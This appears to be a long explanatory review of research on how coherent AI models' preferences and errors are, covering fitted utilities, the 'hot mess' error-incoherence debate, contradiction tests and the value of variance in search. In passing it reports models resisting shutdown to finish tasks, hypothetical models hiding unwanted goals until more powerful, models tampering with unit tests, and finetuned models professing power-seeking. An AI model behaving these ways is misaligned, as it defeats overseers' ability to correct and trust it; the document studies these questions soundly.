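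They first fitted utilities to seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes came from four groups: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and enacting policies. This gave 28 utility functions, one for each model and group. These functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and the worst predicted 88.9%, so by the usual test the models had coherent preferences.

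Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's piece won. Each prompt had two versions. In one, the sponsor promised an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other, one from the bottom third of the same group. A panel of three language models compared the pieces without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

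Across 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average benefit is probably under four percentage points. No model showed a reliable benefit on any of the four tasks.

A null result could also mean that the judges could not recognise better writing, or that the models were already doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by keeping the same prize, funding for a children's hospital, and adding a plea about the importance of the competition and of performing well. The piece written with the plea won 76.8% of the time, and the effect was statistically reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Telling a model it was a "world-class" writer rather than a "skilled" one also helped, with a win rate of 61.2%.

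Models did worse work when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, winning only 40.5% of the time against work for a competition with no stated prize. So they do process the consequences they are offered. They may have learned in training to avoid helping certain causes, which is different from working harder for outcomes that rank higher in their fitted utilities.

Several further checks also found no effect of preferred outcomes:

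- A bigger difference in utility between the two prizes made no difference to the result.
- Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help.
- The promise of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize.
- Work for preferred outcomes won 48.6% of the time against work from the ordinary prompt, the same one that the plea had easily beaten.

Most of the less preferred prizes were good things too, so a conscientious writer might try equally hard to save either group of people. But even that writer should try harder for 1,000 lives than for nothing. The possibility that the models didn't believe in the sponsor is harder to rule out. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most capable models of the time because of their cost, and those might behave differently.

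Other attempts to predict behaviour from measured preferences have had mixed results. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* ranked the values models expressed in answers to chat questions and found that the rankings only sometimes predicted behaviour in new settings.

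### Choices about money

Models look more coherent when they choose between investments. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between options such as an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation measures how much the return varies.

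They took advantage of the way language models produce text. A model assigns a score to every token that could come next. If uA and uB are the scores of the answers "A" and "B", and we ignore all other tokens, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = e^(uA/τ) / (e^(uA/τ) + e^(uB/τ))

where τ is the temperature, a setting that makes choices more random as it rises. Economists use the same formula to describe people whose utilities vary randomly. With people they have to estimate the utilities from choices, whereas with an open model they can read the scores directly. But the formula doesn't make a model coherent, because the scores could change arbitrarily from one set of options to the next.

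Buchanan and Foster therefore checked whether the scores followed consistent rules across different sets of options. The models were perfect or nearly perfect at avoiding investments with a lower return and more risk, ranking investments without cycles (such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), and responding smoothly to small changes in return and risk. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees.

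The models were less consistent when irrelevant details changed. Moving an option to a different position could change its score, and adding a third, clearly worse investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These effects rarely changed the choice itself unless the model was close to indifferent. Training could also give an open model a particular level of risk aversion, so a model's initial attitude to risk needn't be permanent.

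Models are less coherent when they have to give amounts. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a user's wishes to six models and asked them about flights, apartments and hotels. For some questions, the models had to estimate the most the user would pay for an item. For others, they had to estimate how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and another.

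The answers to these questions should fit together. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $200 for a room in hotel X and $260 for one in hotel Y, and the rooms cost $150 and $180. The user would gain $50 from X and $80 from Y, so the price of Y could rise by $30 before the two offers were equally good. If the model's answer for that rise is $10 instead, no single set of dollar values can account for its answers. Ford and colleagues averaged many answers to each question, which should remove most random variation, and still found large mismatches. But the models were estimating what somebody else would pay, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the models' own preferences.

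*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes a related problem in four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In its main example, a small business asks a model which sales lead to call first, and the model recommends one with an 80% chance of a $300 job. But when the business asks in a separate session how to price each lead, the model puts a higher price on the lead with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. Taken at face value, these answers are circular, because the model prefers the safe lead to the risky one, the risky lead to a sum of money slightly below its price, and that sum to the safe lead. People often make the same reversal in experiments.

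### What a fitted utility shows about motives

These results can all be true because a rough ranking is enough to predict most choices. Suppose a model sorts outcomes into ten equally large classes, from dreadful to wonderful. It chooses the outcome from the better class, or chooses arbitrarily if both are in the same class. Two random outcomes share a class about 10% of the time, so a fitted utility function can predict the other 90% of choices correctly, plus about half of the arbitrary ones. That gives an accuracy of about 95%, similar to the experiment by Zhou and Ackerman.

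The models contradicted themselves on exchange rates, dollar values and comparisons between slightly different versions of an option, all of which depend on much finer distinctions. The held-out pairs also come from the same questions about the same outcomes, so they don't test whether the ranking would hold in a different task. The investment choices may be more coherent because every option consists of two numbers, and one simple trade-off between them covers all cases.

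Even a perfect fit would only describe how a model answers when asked to choose. A dog show judge can rank a hundred dogs consistently without wanting to own any of them, and you couldn't tell from the ranking how hard the judge would work to get one. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. This is a reason to look for self-protective behaviour, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4o would act to protect itself.

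Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences that seem misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. This is reasonable if the concern is an agent that plans and works towards the outcomes it prefers. But when an agent's job is to choose, a biased ranking can do harm even if the agent has no motive. If an aid agency let a model decide which country's request to answer first, the model's bias would affect where the aid went, even if the model would make little effort to help the countries it favours.

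Models could still have motives despite the failure of these prizes. In the shutdown experiments, some models went to considerable lengths to finish a set of maths problems, which a list of preferences between kayaks, policies and asteroids would not have predicted.

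## Do more capable models fail less consistently?

More capable models give more consistent answers overall, mainly because they make fewer mistakes. But on hard questions, inconsistent mistakes sometimes make up a larger share of those that remain. Researchers disagree about what to conclude from that share about the dangers of future AI.

### The hot mess conjecture

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Many arguments about dangerous AI assume the opposite, that a machine much smarter than people will also pursue its goals much more single-mindedly. He doubted this because humans seem to be the smartest animals, yet they change their goals and constantly sabotage themselves. He also doubted it because when language models misbehave, they are almost never pursuing some other clear goal,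 and small changes in wording or a different random seed can change what they do.

Sohl-Dickstein tested the conjecture with the help of 14 people he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence. Nobody ranked both, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, and this held separately for living creatures, organisations and machine learning models.

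Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and listed several weaknesses. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed widely about coherence, so they may not all have been ranking the same thing. Intelligent entities may also look incoherent only because people understand less of what they do. A crow, for example, could be as coherent as a sea anemone.

The choice of organisations may have produced part of the result too. People asked to list organisations think of notable ones, and organisations that are neither clever nor well coordinated seldom become notable. If the list leaves those out, intelligence and coherence can look negatively correlated even if they are unrelated among organisations in general.

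Even if smarter agents are less coherent, they may still achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% has an effectiveness of 30.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

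Sohl-Dickstein restated the conjecture in a footnote in terms of bias and variance. He predicted that when a superintelligent AI fails to do what people want, the failure will mostly be variance. Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested existing models by measuring their error-incoherence, which is the total variance divided by the total error over a set of questions. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means its average answer is correct and all its mistakes are departures from that average.

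They tried several ways of splitting error into squared bias and variance and found similar patterns with each. In the easiest one to follow, an answer is a list of numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other. The error is the squared distance between this list and the list for the correct answer. The purchasing assistant says in seven runs out of ten that a glue meets the fire rules. If the glue does meet them, the correct list is (1, 0) and the assistant's average is (0.7, 0.3). The squared bias is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The variance is the average squared distance of the individual answers from (0.7, 0.3), which is 0.42. So the average error is 0.18 + 0.42 = 0.60, and the error-incoherence is 0.42/0.60, or 70%.

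If the glue actually fails the rules, the variance is still 0.42, but the squared bias rises to 0.98 and the error-incoherence drops to 30%, even though the assistant's ten answers are the same in both cases.

Hägele and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions about graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU). They also used SWE-bench, in which a model repairs faults in real software and unit tests (small automatic checks) show whether the repair works, and a set of safety questions, such as how the model feels about being disconnected. The models were current in the summer of 2025 and included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. Each model generally answered each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers gave the model ten different sets of example questions and collected three answers after each.

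### Longer reasoning

The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This held for every task and model in the study, and Hägele and colleagues call it their most robust finding.

Harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so difficulty could explain the pattern. One commenter thought this made the result trivially obvious. To check, the researchers split each question's answers into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with more reasoning.

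If accuracy is the same but variance is higher, the wrong answers must be more scattered. Suppose a model gets a question right in 5 of 15 short runs and in 5 of 15 long ones. The ten wrong answers are all B in the short runs, while in the long runs four are B, three are C and three are D. With the squared-distance version, error-incoherence is 33% for the short runs and 55% for the long ones.

This doesn't prove that reasoning for longer makes a model less consistent. A critic of the study pointed out that on many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only a few of the options, while a long one can support more. The scatter would then come from the questions rather than the models. Alternatively, a model may reason for longer because it has already become confused during that run, much as an agent in trouble may start trying unusual tools.

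The study contains some evidence that longer reasoning doesn't in itself make errors more incoherent. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They think this is probably because the models had more room to backtrack and correct themselves.

Another critic argued that the measure combines three kinds of failure that need different remedies. Suppose the purchasing assistant buys a three-phase bandsaw for a building with single-phase power. It may have read the rule about power and lost track of it, never asked what power the building had, or remembered the rule but given it too little weight against a low price. The critic suggested repeating failed runs with the rule restated just before the purchase, and then with an explicit chance to ask for information. Failures that persisted after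 both changes would suggest a problem with the model's values. The critic expected most of the inconsistency in long runs to come from losing track of information, but offered no experiment to support this.

### Larger models

The results for model size are less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As size increased, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions but rose somewhat on the hardest ones, where bias fell faster than variance, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models.

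The study's abstract emphasised that larger models are more incoherent in several settings. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the pseudonymous RobertM called this emphasis selective, because larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. For example, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest group.

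One of the study's authors replied that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets, because results from language models were mixed but the 2023 survey and an experiment with small artificial networks both linked greater capability with less coherence. That is a fair description, but the survey and the network experiment are the least informative about how language models fail. The survey recorded people's impressions, and the artificial networks did only one simple task.

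That task was to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. The program starts at a random point and moves towards the bottom in fixed-size steps. The researchers generated 20,000 of its paths and trained networks of different sizes to predict each next step. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias was how far the average finishing point lay from the bottom, and variance was how widely the finishing points were scattered.

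Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster, so error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. RobertM objected that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability. They lost the path and got stuck, rather than heading competently for the wrong place. This seems right, so the experiment can't show whether a capable AI would be more likely to have the wrong goal or to pursue the right one badly.

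The discussion changed how the team presented its work. One member apologised for the hastily written blog post, and the revised post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence", because the measure doesn't cover how often a model fails or how coherent its successful attempts are.

### Averaging several attempts

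People can reduce variance by asking a model the same question several times and averaging the answers, which researchers call ensembling. If one answer has variance V and the answers are independent, the average of E answers has variance V/E. The bias B stays the same, so the error-incoherence becomes

(V/E) / (B² + V/E)

If the glue meets the fire rules, averaging ten of the assistant's answers cuts the variance from 0.42 to 0.042 and the total error from 0.60 to 0.22. Error-incoherence falls from 70% to 19%. If the glue doesn't meet the rules, averaging only cuts the total error from 1.40 to 1.02, because most of that error is bias.

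Hägele and colleagues confirmed the 1/E pattern by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaging up to 32 at a time. But they note that averaging is often impractical for an agent that acts in the world. Such an agent often can't take an action several times and average the results. Variance tends to build up over a series of actions unless something corrects the errors along the way.

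### Does inconsistent failure make misalignment less likely?

Hägele and colleagues see their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal that nobody trained it to have. RobertM replied with the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, but its total error is tiny, so a high error-incoherence doesn't rule out that the model could coherently work against people's interests.

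One of the study's authors thought people would still be much better off with a model whose errors were mostly variance than with one whose errors were mostly bias. If such a high-variance model pursued a goal it had not been trained for, that goal would vary between copies and over time, so the harm would be less likely to accumulate.

That reply assumes that errors in tests resemble the failures people worry about. A model that concealed an unwanted goal until it had more power would behave well in the meantime. Its few errors in tests might be random slips, which would give it a high error-incoherence and reveal nothing about its goal. The author answered that a deceptive model fits the framework as a case of bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. That is true once the model acts on its goal, but the experiments only include errors made during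 the tests.

One defender of the study gave a better reason to think the results matter. Suppose training makes a model very good at achieving goals in general before it gives the model the right goal. The model should then fail consistently, because it can find the best way to reach the goal it has and would rarely do anything else. Researchers have seen this on a small scale, in a game where an agent was supposed to collect a coin but had learned to run to the right. If capable models instead fail inconsistently, that is some evidence against this picture. Even the defender thought a well-calibrated summary would call it extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

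Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model produces a long chain of states, each leading to the next, and only a vanishingly small fraction of all such systems steadily optimise one objective. RobertM quoted a response by the model Claude Opus 4.5, which pointed out that only a vanishingly small fraction produce grammatical English either, yet language models clearly do. The author who replied accepted the comparison and said that developers have to work hard for nearly every useful property. But developers do work hard to make agents that finish long tasks, so the argument is little help in predicting how consistent those agents will be.

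The study doesn't cover goals that people train into a model by mistake. All its tasks had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues didn't think the training objectives were badly chosen for them. They worry that when developers do reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will become the main source of error, because a more capable model will have less of every other kind. For example, a model rewarded for passing unit tests might learn to tamper with the tests, and a more capable one might do so more reliably.

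### Why the ratio rises as accuracy improves

Graham and colleagues re-examined error-incoherence in October 2026 and found that it can rank models in surprising ways. They made up several sets of nine answers to a question with three options and scored them with the original study's own code:

| The nine answers (A is correct) | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| A eight times, B once | 1.000 |
| A four times, B three times, C twice | 0.997 |
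| A, B and C three times each | 0.940 |
| A once, B eight times | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest possible incoherence score, higher than a model whose answers are spread evenly over the three options.

This results from how the study's main version of the split finds a model's typical answer. For each option, it takes the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model's answers give to that option. A single-letter answer gives the chosen option a probability of almost 1 and each of the others about 10⁻¹². In the top row of the table, the geometric mean for A is about two billion times the one for B, so the typical answer is almost entirely A. Since A is correct, almost all of the error counts as variance rather than bias.

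For answers of this kind, the error-incoherence of a question is approximately

(share of answers that differ from the most common one) / (share of answers that are wrong)

The ratio is 1 when the most common answer is correct, because the two shares are then the same. If the model gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the correct answer once, the ratio is (1/9) / (8/9), or 0.125.

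The squared-distance version has a similar property. If a model gives only two different answers to a question and is wrong a fraction q of the time, its error is 2q and its variance is 2q(1 − q). The ratio of variance to error is therefore 1 − q, which is the model's accuracy. That is why the assistant's answers about the glue scored 70% when the glue met the rules and 30% when it didn't.

Across a set of questions, the main version's ratio is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. It can therefore rise even when a model becomes more consistent. Suppose a small model always gets 40 out of 100 questions right, always gives the same wrong answer to another 40, and is right 70% of the time on the remaining 20. It departs from its most common answer 6% of the time and is wrong 46% of the time,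 so its error-incoherence is 13%. A large model always gets 88 questions right, always gives the same wrong answer to 2, and is right 90% of the time on the other 10. It departs from its most common answer 1% of the time and is wrong 3% of the time, so its error-incoherence is 33%.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data:

- the entropy of a model's answers, which is higher when they are spread more evenly over more options
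- how often two answers to the same question disagree
- how often an answer differs from the model's most common one
- how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same was true on GPQA. But error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest.

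The score of 1.000 makes sense as a description of the kind of mistake a model makes. A model that is right eight times out of nine has made a one-off mistake, and asking again will usually fix it. But the score is a misleading measure of the model's overall coherence, and its rise with model size doesn't show that larger models behave more erratically.

However, the effect of accuracy doesn't explain the findings about longer reasoning. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer, which by itself would tend to lower error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose. And when the researchers compared longer and shorter answers to the same questions, accuracy hardly differed.

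### Counting contradictions

Graham and colleagues also designed their own test of 175 short questions. A coherent model can vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference between the options, and the questions were intended to rule out both. They include whether it's fine to drive home after four beers, and what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself onto servers outside its developers' control. Models can answer in their own words, and a model that always says a question is unclear counts as consistent.

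Each model answered every question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the answers into groups, such that no single agent could sincerely hold the positions of two different groups. If a fraction pₖ of the answers falls into group k, the score for the question is the entropy

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

The score is measured in nats, the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. It is 0 if all 20 answers are compatible, about 0.20 if one answer contradicts the other 19, and 0.69 if the answers split evenly between two positions. Raising e to the power of the score, H, gives an effective number of positions, which is 2 for an even two-way split.

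The researchers tested 16 chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models averaged 0.06 nats, or about 1.06 positions per question. A model would get roughly this score if, on 30% of the questions, one answer in 20 contradicted the rest, and it never contradicted itself on the others. Each model held a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

These models included Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which Hägele and colleagues had also tested. In that study, Sonnet 4 switched between two options almost every time it answered one question about being disconnected. They had picked that question because its answers varied unusually widely, but the contrast shows how much the results depend on the choice of questions.

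Models trained further on a narrow set of examples did much worse. Researchers make such models to study misalignment, and Graham and colleagues built theirs from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One that had learned to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws averaged 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 positions per question. When asked whether it had goals its developers hadn't intended, it gave one answer that it always strove for power and another that it wanted to make the world a better place.

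Another model was trained on harmless-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. Earlier researchers had reported that it took on Hitler's persona. Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. This suggests that the training made Hitler a likely answer to many questions rather than giving the model a stable identity. Researchers can't distinguish between these two effects if they only count how often such a model gives a misaligned answer.

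Some of the contradictions may come from a loss of ability. The insecure-code model scored 16 percentage points lower than GPT-4.1 on a test of school mathematics, and a model that had learned to exploit scoring rules lost 20 points. But most of the narrowly trained models lost almost no points and still contradicted themselves more than GPT-4.1. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data returned consistency to normal for two models trained on politically slanted economics.

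The sorting of answers appears reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 grouped 87 artificial sets of answers exactly as the researchers had constructed them, and a much smaller model agreed with it 92% of the time about whether a set contained more than one position. The choice of questions is a bigger limitation. Many have an answer that developers train their models to give, which favours ordinary chat models. The test can also miss rare contradictions. If 1% of a model's answers to a question contradict the rest, there's an 82% chance that a sample of 20 will include none of them.

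### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Rare mistakes matter more when someone needs a model to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the models attempted them repeatedly.

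The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. When a family of prompts counted as solved only if the model succeeded consistently across its variants and repeated attempts, their average fell to 85.8%. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent attempts in a row right only 89% of the time. These models also solved every family at least once, so their failures were mostly due to inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

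The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, which excluded prompts that all five models got right every time.

More capable models still did better by this stricter standard. The researchers compared the share of families each model solved at least once with the share it solved consistently. The gap was 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable model and 80.1 for the least reliable. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with prompts about text and symbols.

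## Why can variance help an agent find large benefits?

Variance helps when an agent can make several attempts and keep only the best one. Bad attempts then waste little more than the effort of making them, and a method whose results vary more has a better chance of producing something exceptional. But somebody has to recognise the exceptional result, which is hardest when good results are rare.

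### Keeping the best attempt

Suppose the furniture workshop asks an AI agent to design a school chair, and judges each design by how many orders it would bring in. Method A modifies last year's chair. Its designs average 60 orders, with a standard deviation of 5. Method B starts from scratch every time. Its designs average 50 orders, with a standard deviation of 15. The results of both methods follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

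For a single design, the agent should use A. If it makes several and keeps the best, the expected results are as follows:

| Number of designs | Best design's lead over the average, in standard deviations | Best with A | Best with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 62.8 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 64.2 | 62.7 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 67.7 | 73.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 72.5 | 87.6 |

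*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online guide, gives the leads in the second column, which are the same for every normal distribution. B starts 10 orders behind A but gains 10 more orders than A for each standard deviation of lead. B therefore overtakes A once the lead exceeds 1 standard deviation, which happens at four designs.

The difference is even larger if the workshop needs a chair that brings in at least 80 orders. A hundred designs by method A have a 0.3% chance of including one, while a hundred by method B have a 90% chance.

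A common approximation for the expected best of N attempts is

mean + standard deviation × √(2 ln N)

This formula shows that extra attempts bring diminishing returns, but its estimates are too high for most practical purposes. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives it as an upper limit. For 100 designs, the formula predicts a lead of 3.03 standard deviations, when the true figure is 2.51. It also predicts that B overtakes A at two designs, when the true number is four. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a better formula for the lead, (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴, which predicts 2.50 for 100 designs.

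The first 100 designs by method B raise the expected best from 50 to 87.6. Another 9,900 would add only about 20 more orders.

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, point out that most organisations looking for a new product would prefer 99 bad ideas and one outstanding idea to 100 merely good ones. A manufacturer would prefer 100 good units, because it would have to scrap the 99 bad ones. Variety is therefore useful while a company is designing a product, but it should be kept as low as possible once production starts.

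### Which option to try first

An agent often has several options, and investigating each one takes resources. Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solved a version of this problem. An agent faces closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward. For each box, it knows the fee to open it and the probability of each possible reward. It can open the boxes in any order and stop at any time, but it keeps only the best reward it has found.

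Weitzman gives each box a reservation value z. If we leave out delays, z is the number that satisfies

cost = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where X is the reward in the box and E means the average over its possible values. The right-hand side is the expected improvement from opening the box when the agent already has a reward of z. So z is the size of reward at which the agent no longer cares whether it opens the box. The best strategy is to open the box with the highest z next, and to stop once the best reward so far exceeds the z of every box still closed.

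Suppose each box costs 1 to open. One box certainly contains 55, so its z is 54. Another contains 100 with probability 0.2 and is otherwise empty. Its z satisfies 0.2 × (100 − z) = 1, which gives 95. The agent should open the risky box first, although its average reward is only 20.

The agent opens the risky box first because finding the 100 would end the search and save the cost of opening the safe box. Opening the risky box first is worth 62.2 on average, after costs, and opening the safe one first is worth 62, so the order makes little difference here. Being willing to open the risky box at all matters much more, because the safe box alone is worth 54.

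Weitzman's example concerns two technologies for making the same product. The first would save 100 or 55, with equal probability. The second would save 240 with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise nothing, and it costs more to develop and takes twice as long. On its own, the first project is worth 55.5 and the second only 19.7. Yet a company that can develop both should start with the second, because the expected value is then 56.3, compared with 55.9 if it starts with the first.

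A box's z depends only on rewards larger than z. If the risky box contained 50 instead of nothing when it failed, its z would still be 95. The agent has no reason to care how bad a failure is, as long as it can discard the result and use something better.

The rule doesn't always favour long shots. If every box might contain the same prize, as when someone is looking for lost keys, the agent should start with the box that has the highest probability of success per unit of cost. An agent that can open only one box should take the safe 55. Weitzman adds that a deadline or a dislike of risk would shift the search towards safer options.

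The rule also depends on the assumption that the agent can't take a box without opening it, as the economist Doval points out. This is why a box certain to contain 55 has a z of only 54. The rule also assumes that the boxes are independent, so it ignores any information that opening one box might give about the others.

### Competing for first place

The organisation theorist James March described a similar choice within organisations in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). Exploration includes search, experimentation and risk-taking, while exploitation means refining and using what the organisation already does well. Both are necessary, and they compete for the same resources. Exploitation usually brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so an organisation that learns from its results tends to do more and more of it.

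Ou (2026), in *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, saw something similar in a team of AI agents that planned, wrote, tested and documented software. Over a week, the agents' changes shrank to things like renaming variables and adjusting log formats, and they never reconsidered the basic design.

In March's first model, too much agreement can stop an organisation from learning. He simulated 50 people and an official set of beliefs about 30 features of the world. The people gradually adopted the official beliefs, which in turn changed to match those of people who were right more often. Beliefs ended up most accurate when the official ones changed quickly but people adopted them slowly. If people conformed too fast, everyone soon held the same beliefs, including the mistaken ones, so there were no differences left for the organisation to learn from.

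When people conformed quickly, replacing some of them with newcomers could help. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they were useful because some of them disagreed with the official beliefs and happened to be right.

In his second model, organisations compete, and only the best performer wins. Each organisation's performance is a random draw from a normal distribution. With only two competitors, the one with the higher average is more likely to win, whatever the variances. As the number of rivals grows, variance matters more, and in the limit the average doesn't matter.

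Suppose a workshop enters one chair designed with method B in a contest where every rival enters one designed with method A. Against one rival, the B workshop wins about 26% of the time. Against 99 rivals, it wins about 7% of the time, seven times the 1% it would win if all entrants had equal chances. It also comes last about 43% of the time, so B would be a terrible choice if the workshop with the worst chair had to close. March notes that variability hurts an organisation that is trying to avoid last place.

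March also suggests that several independent projects can have an advantage over a single coordinated effort, even if their average result is worse. Better coordination probably makes an organisation more reliable and more successful on average, but it may reduce the chance of coming first. This possible drawback of unity of purpose matters only where first place is worth much more than a good result.

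### When the best results are extreme

The case for variance is stronger when payoffs have a heavy upper tail, meaning that extremely good results are much more common than a normal distribution would predict. This can happen when success depends on several factors multiplied together. For example, a product may do extremely well if its design, price and timing are all good, but badly if any one of them is not.

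Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a log-normal distribution. In *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the highest of 10,000 draws averages 3.85 for a standard normal distribution and 49.7 for the corresponding log-normal one. Part of the difference comes from the log-normal distribution's larger standard deviation, but its highest draw is still, on average, about 22 standard deviations above its mean.

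Power laws can have even heavier tails. If the probability of a payoff above x is proportional to 1/x², making 100 times as many attempts multiplies the expected best payoff by about 10. With normal payoffs, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 only raises the expected best payoff from 2.5 standard deviations above the mean to 3.9. Other payoffs have a ceiling, such as full marks in an exam. Once the best attempt is close to the ceiling, more variance can barely improve it.

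Heavy tails also make good methods hard to identify. Suppose method C has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a chair that brings in 100,000 orders, and otherwise produces one that nobody wants. It averages 100 orders per design, more than A or B. But a trial of 50 designs would have a 95% chance of producing nothing of value, in which case an agent that judged methods by their results so far would drop C.

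### When variance pays

Variance pays only if the attempts really differ, failures are cheap and the agent can recognise the best result.

The attempts have to differ in quality. Making a hundred chairs in different colours doesn't help if they would all sell equally well. Restarting an agent doesn't guarantee even superficial variety. Ou repeatedly gave agents a clean computer and let them decide what to do. Claude always built a version of Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of simple cells, and OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do list app. Only the details changed, such as the programming language Claude used. Training that rewards the best of several answers may encourage more variety.

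An agent can lose most of the benefit of variance if its attempts are too similar. Suppose all of B's designs start from the same rough idea, so that the correlation between any two is 0.75. The designs in one batch then have half the usual spread. The expected best of 100 designs drops from 87.6 orders to 68.8, which is lower than A's expected best with independent designs.

Working separately can help people avoid copying each other, but it may help for other reasons too. Girotra and colleagues had 44 students invent products in groups of four. The students either worked together for 30 minutes or worked alone for the first 10 minutes and together for the other 20. Starting alone produced about three times as many ideas, and the best ideas were of higher quality. However, the researchers found no strong evidence that it increased the variance in quality. The improvement came from having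 more ideas and a higher average quality.

The cost of each attempt can also change which method is better. Suppose each chair design costs as much as one order is worth, and the agent has to decide in advance how many designs to make. With B it should make eight, for an expected 63.4 orders after costs, and with A it should make three, for 61.2. If each design costs as much as three orders, the agent does best by making a single design with A, for an expected 57 orders after costs, compared with at most 53.7 with B.

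Some failures also destroy what the agent already has. Weitzman's formula can include a chance that opening a box causes an accident, which wipes out every reward and ends the search. In the earlier example, the box that might contain 100 is not worth opening if the chance of an accident is more than about 13%.

### Choosing with a noisy verifier

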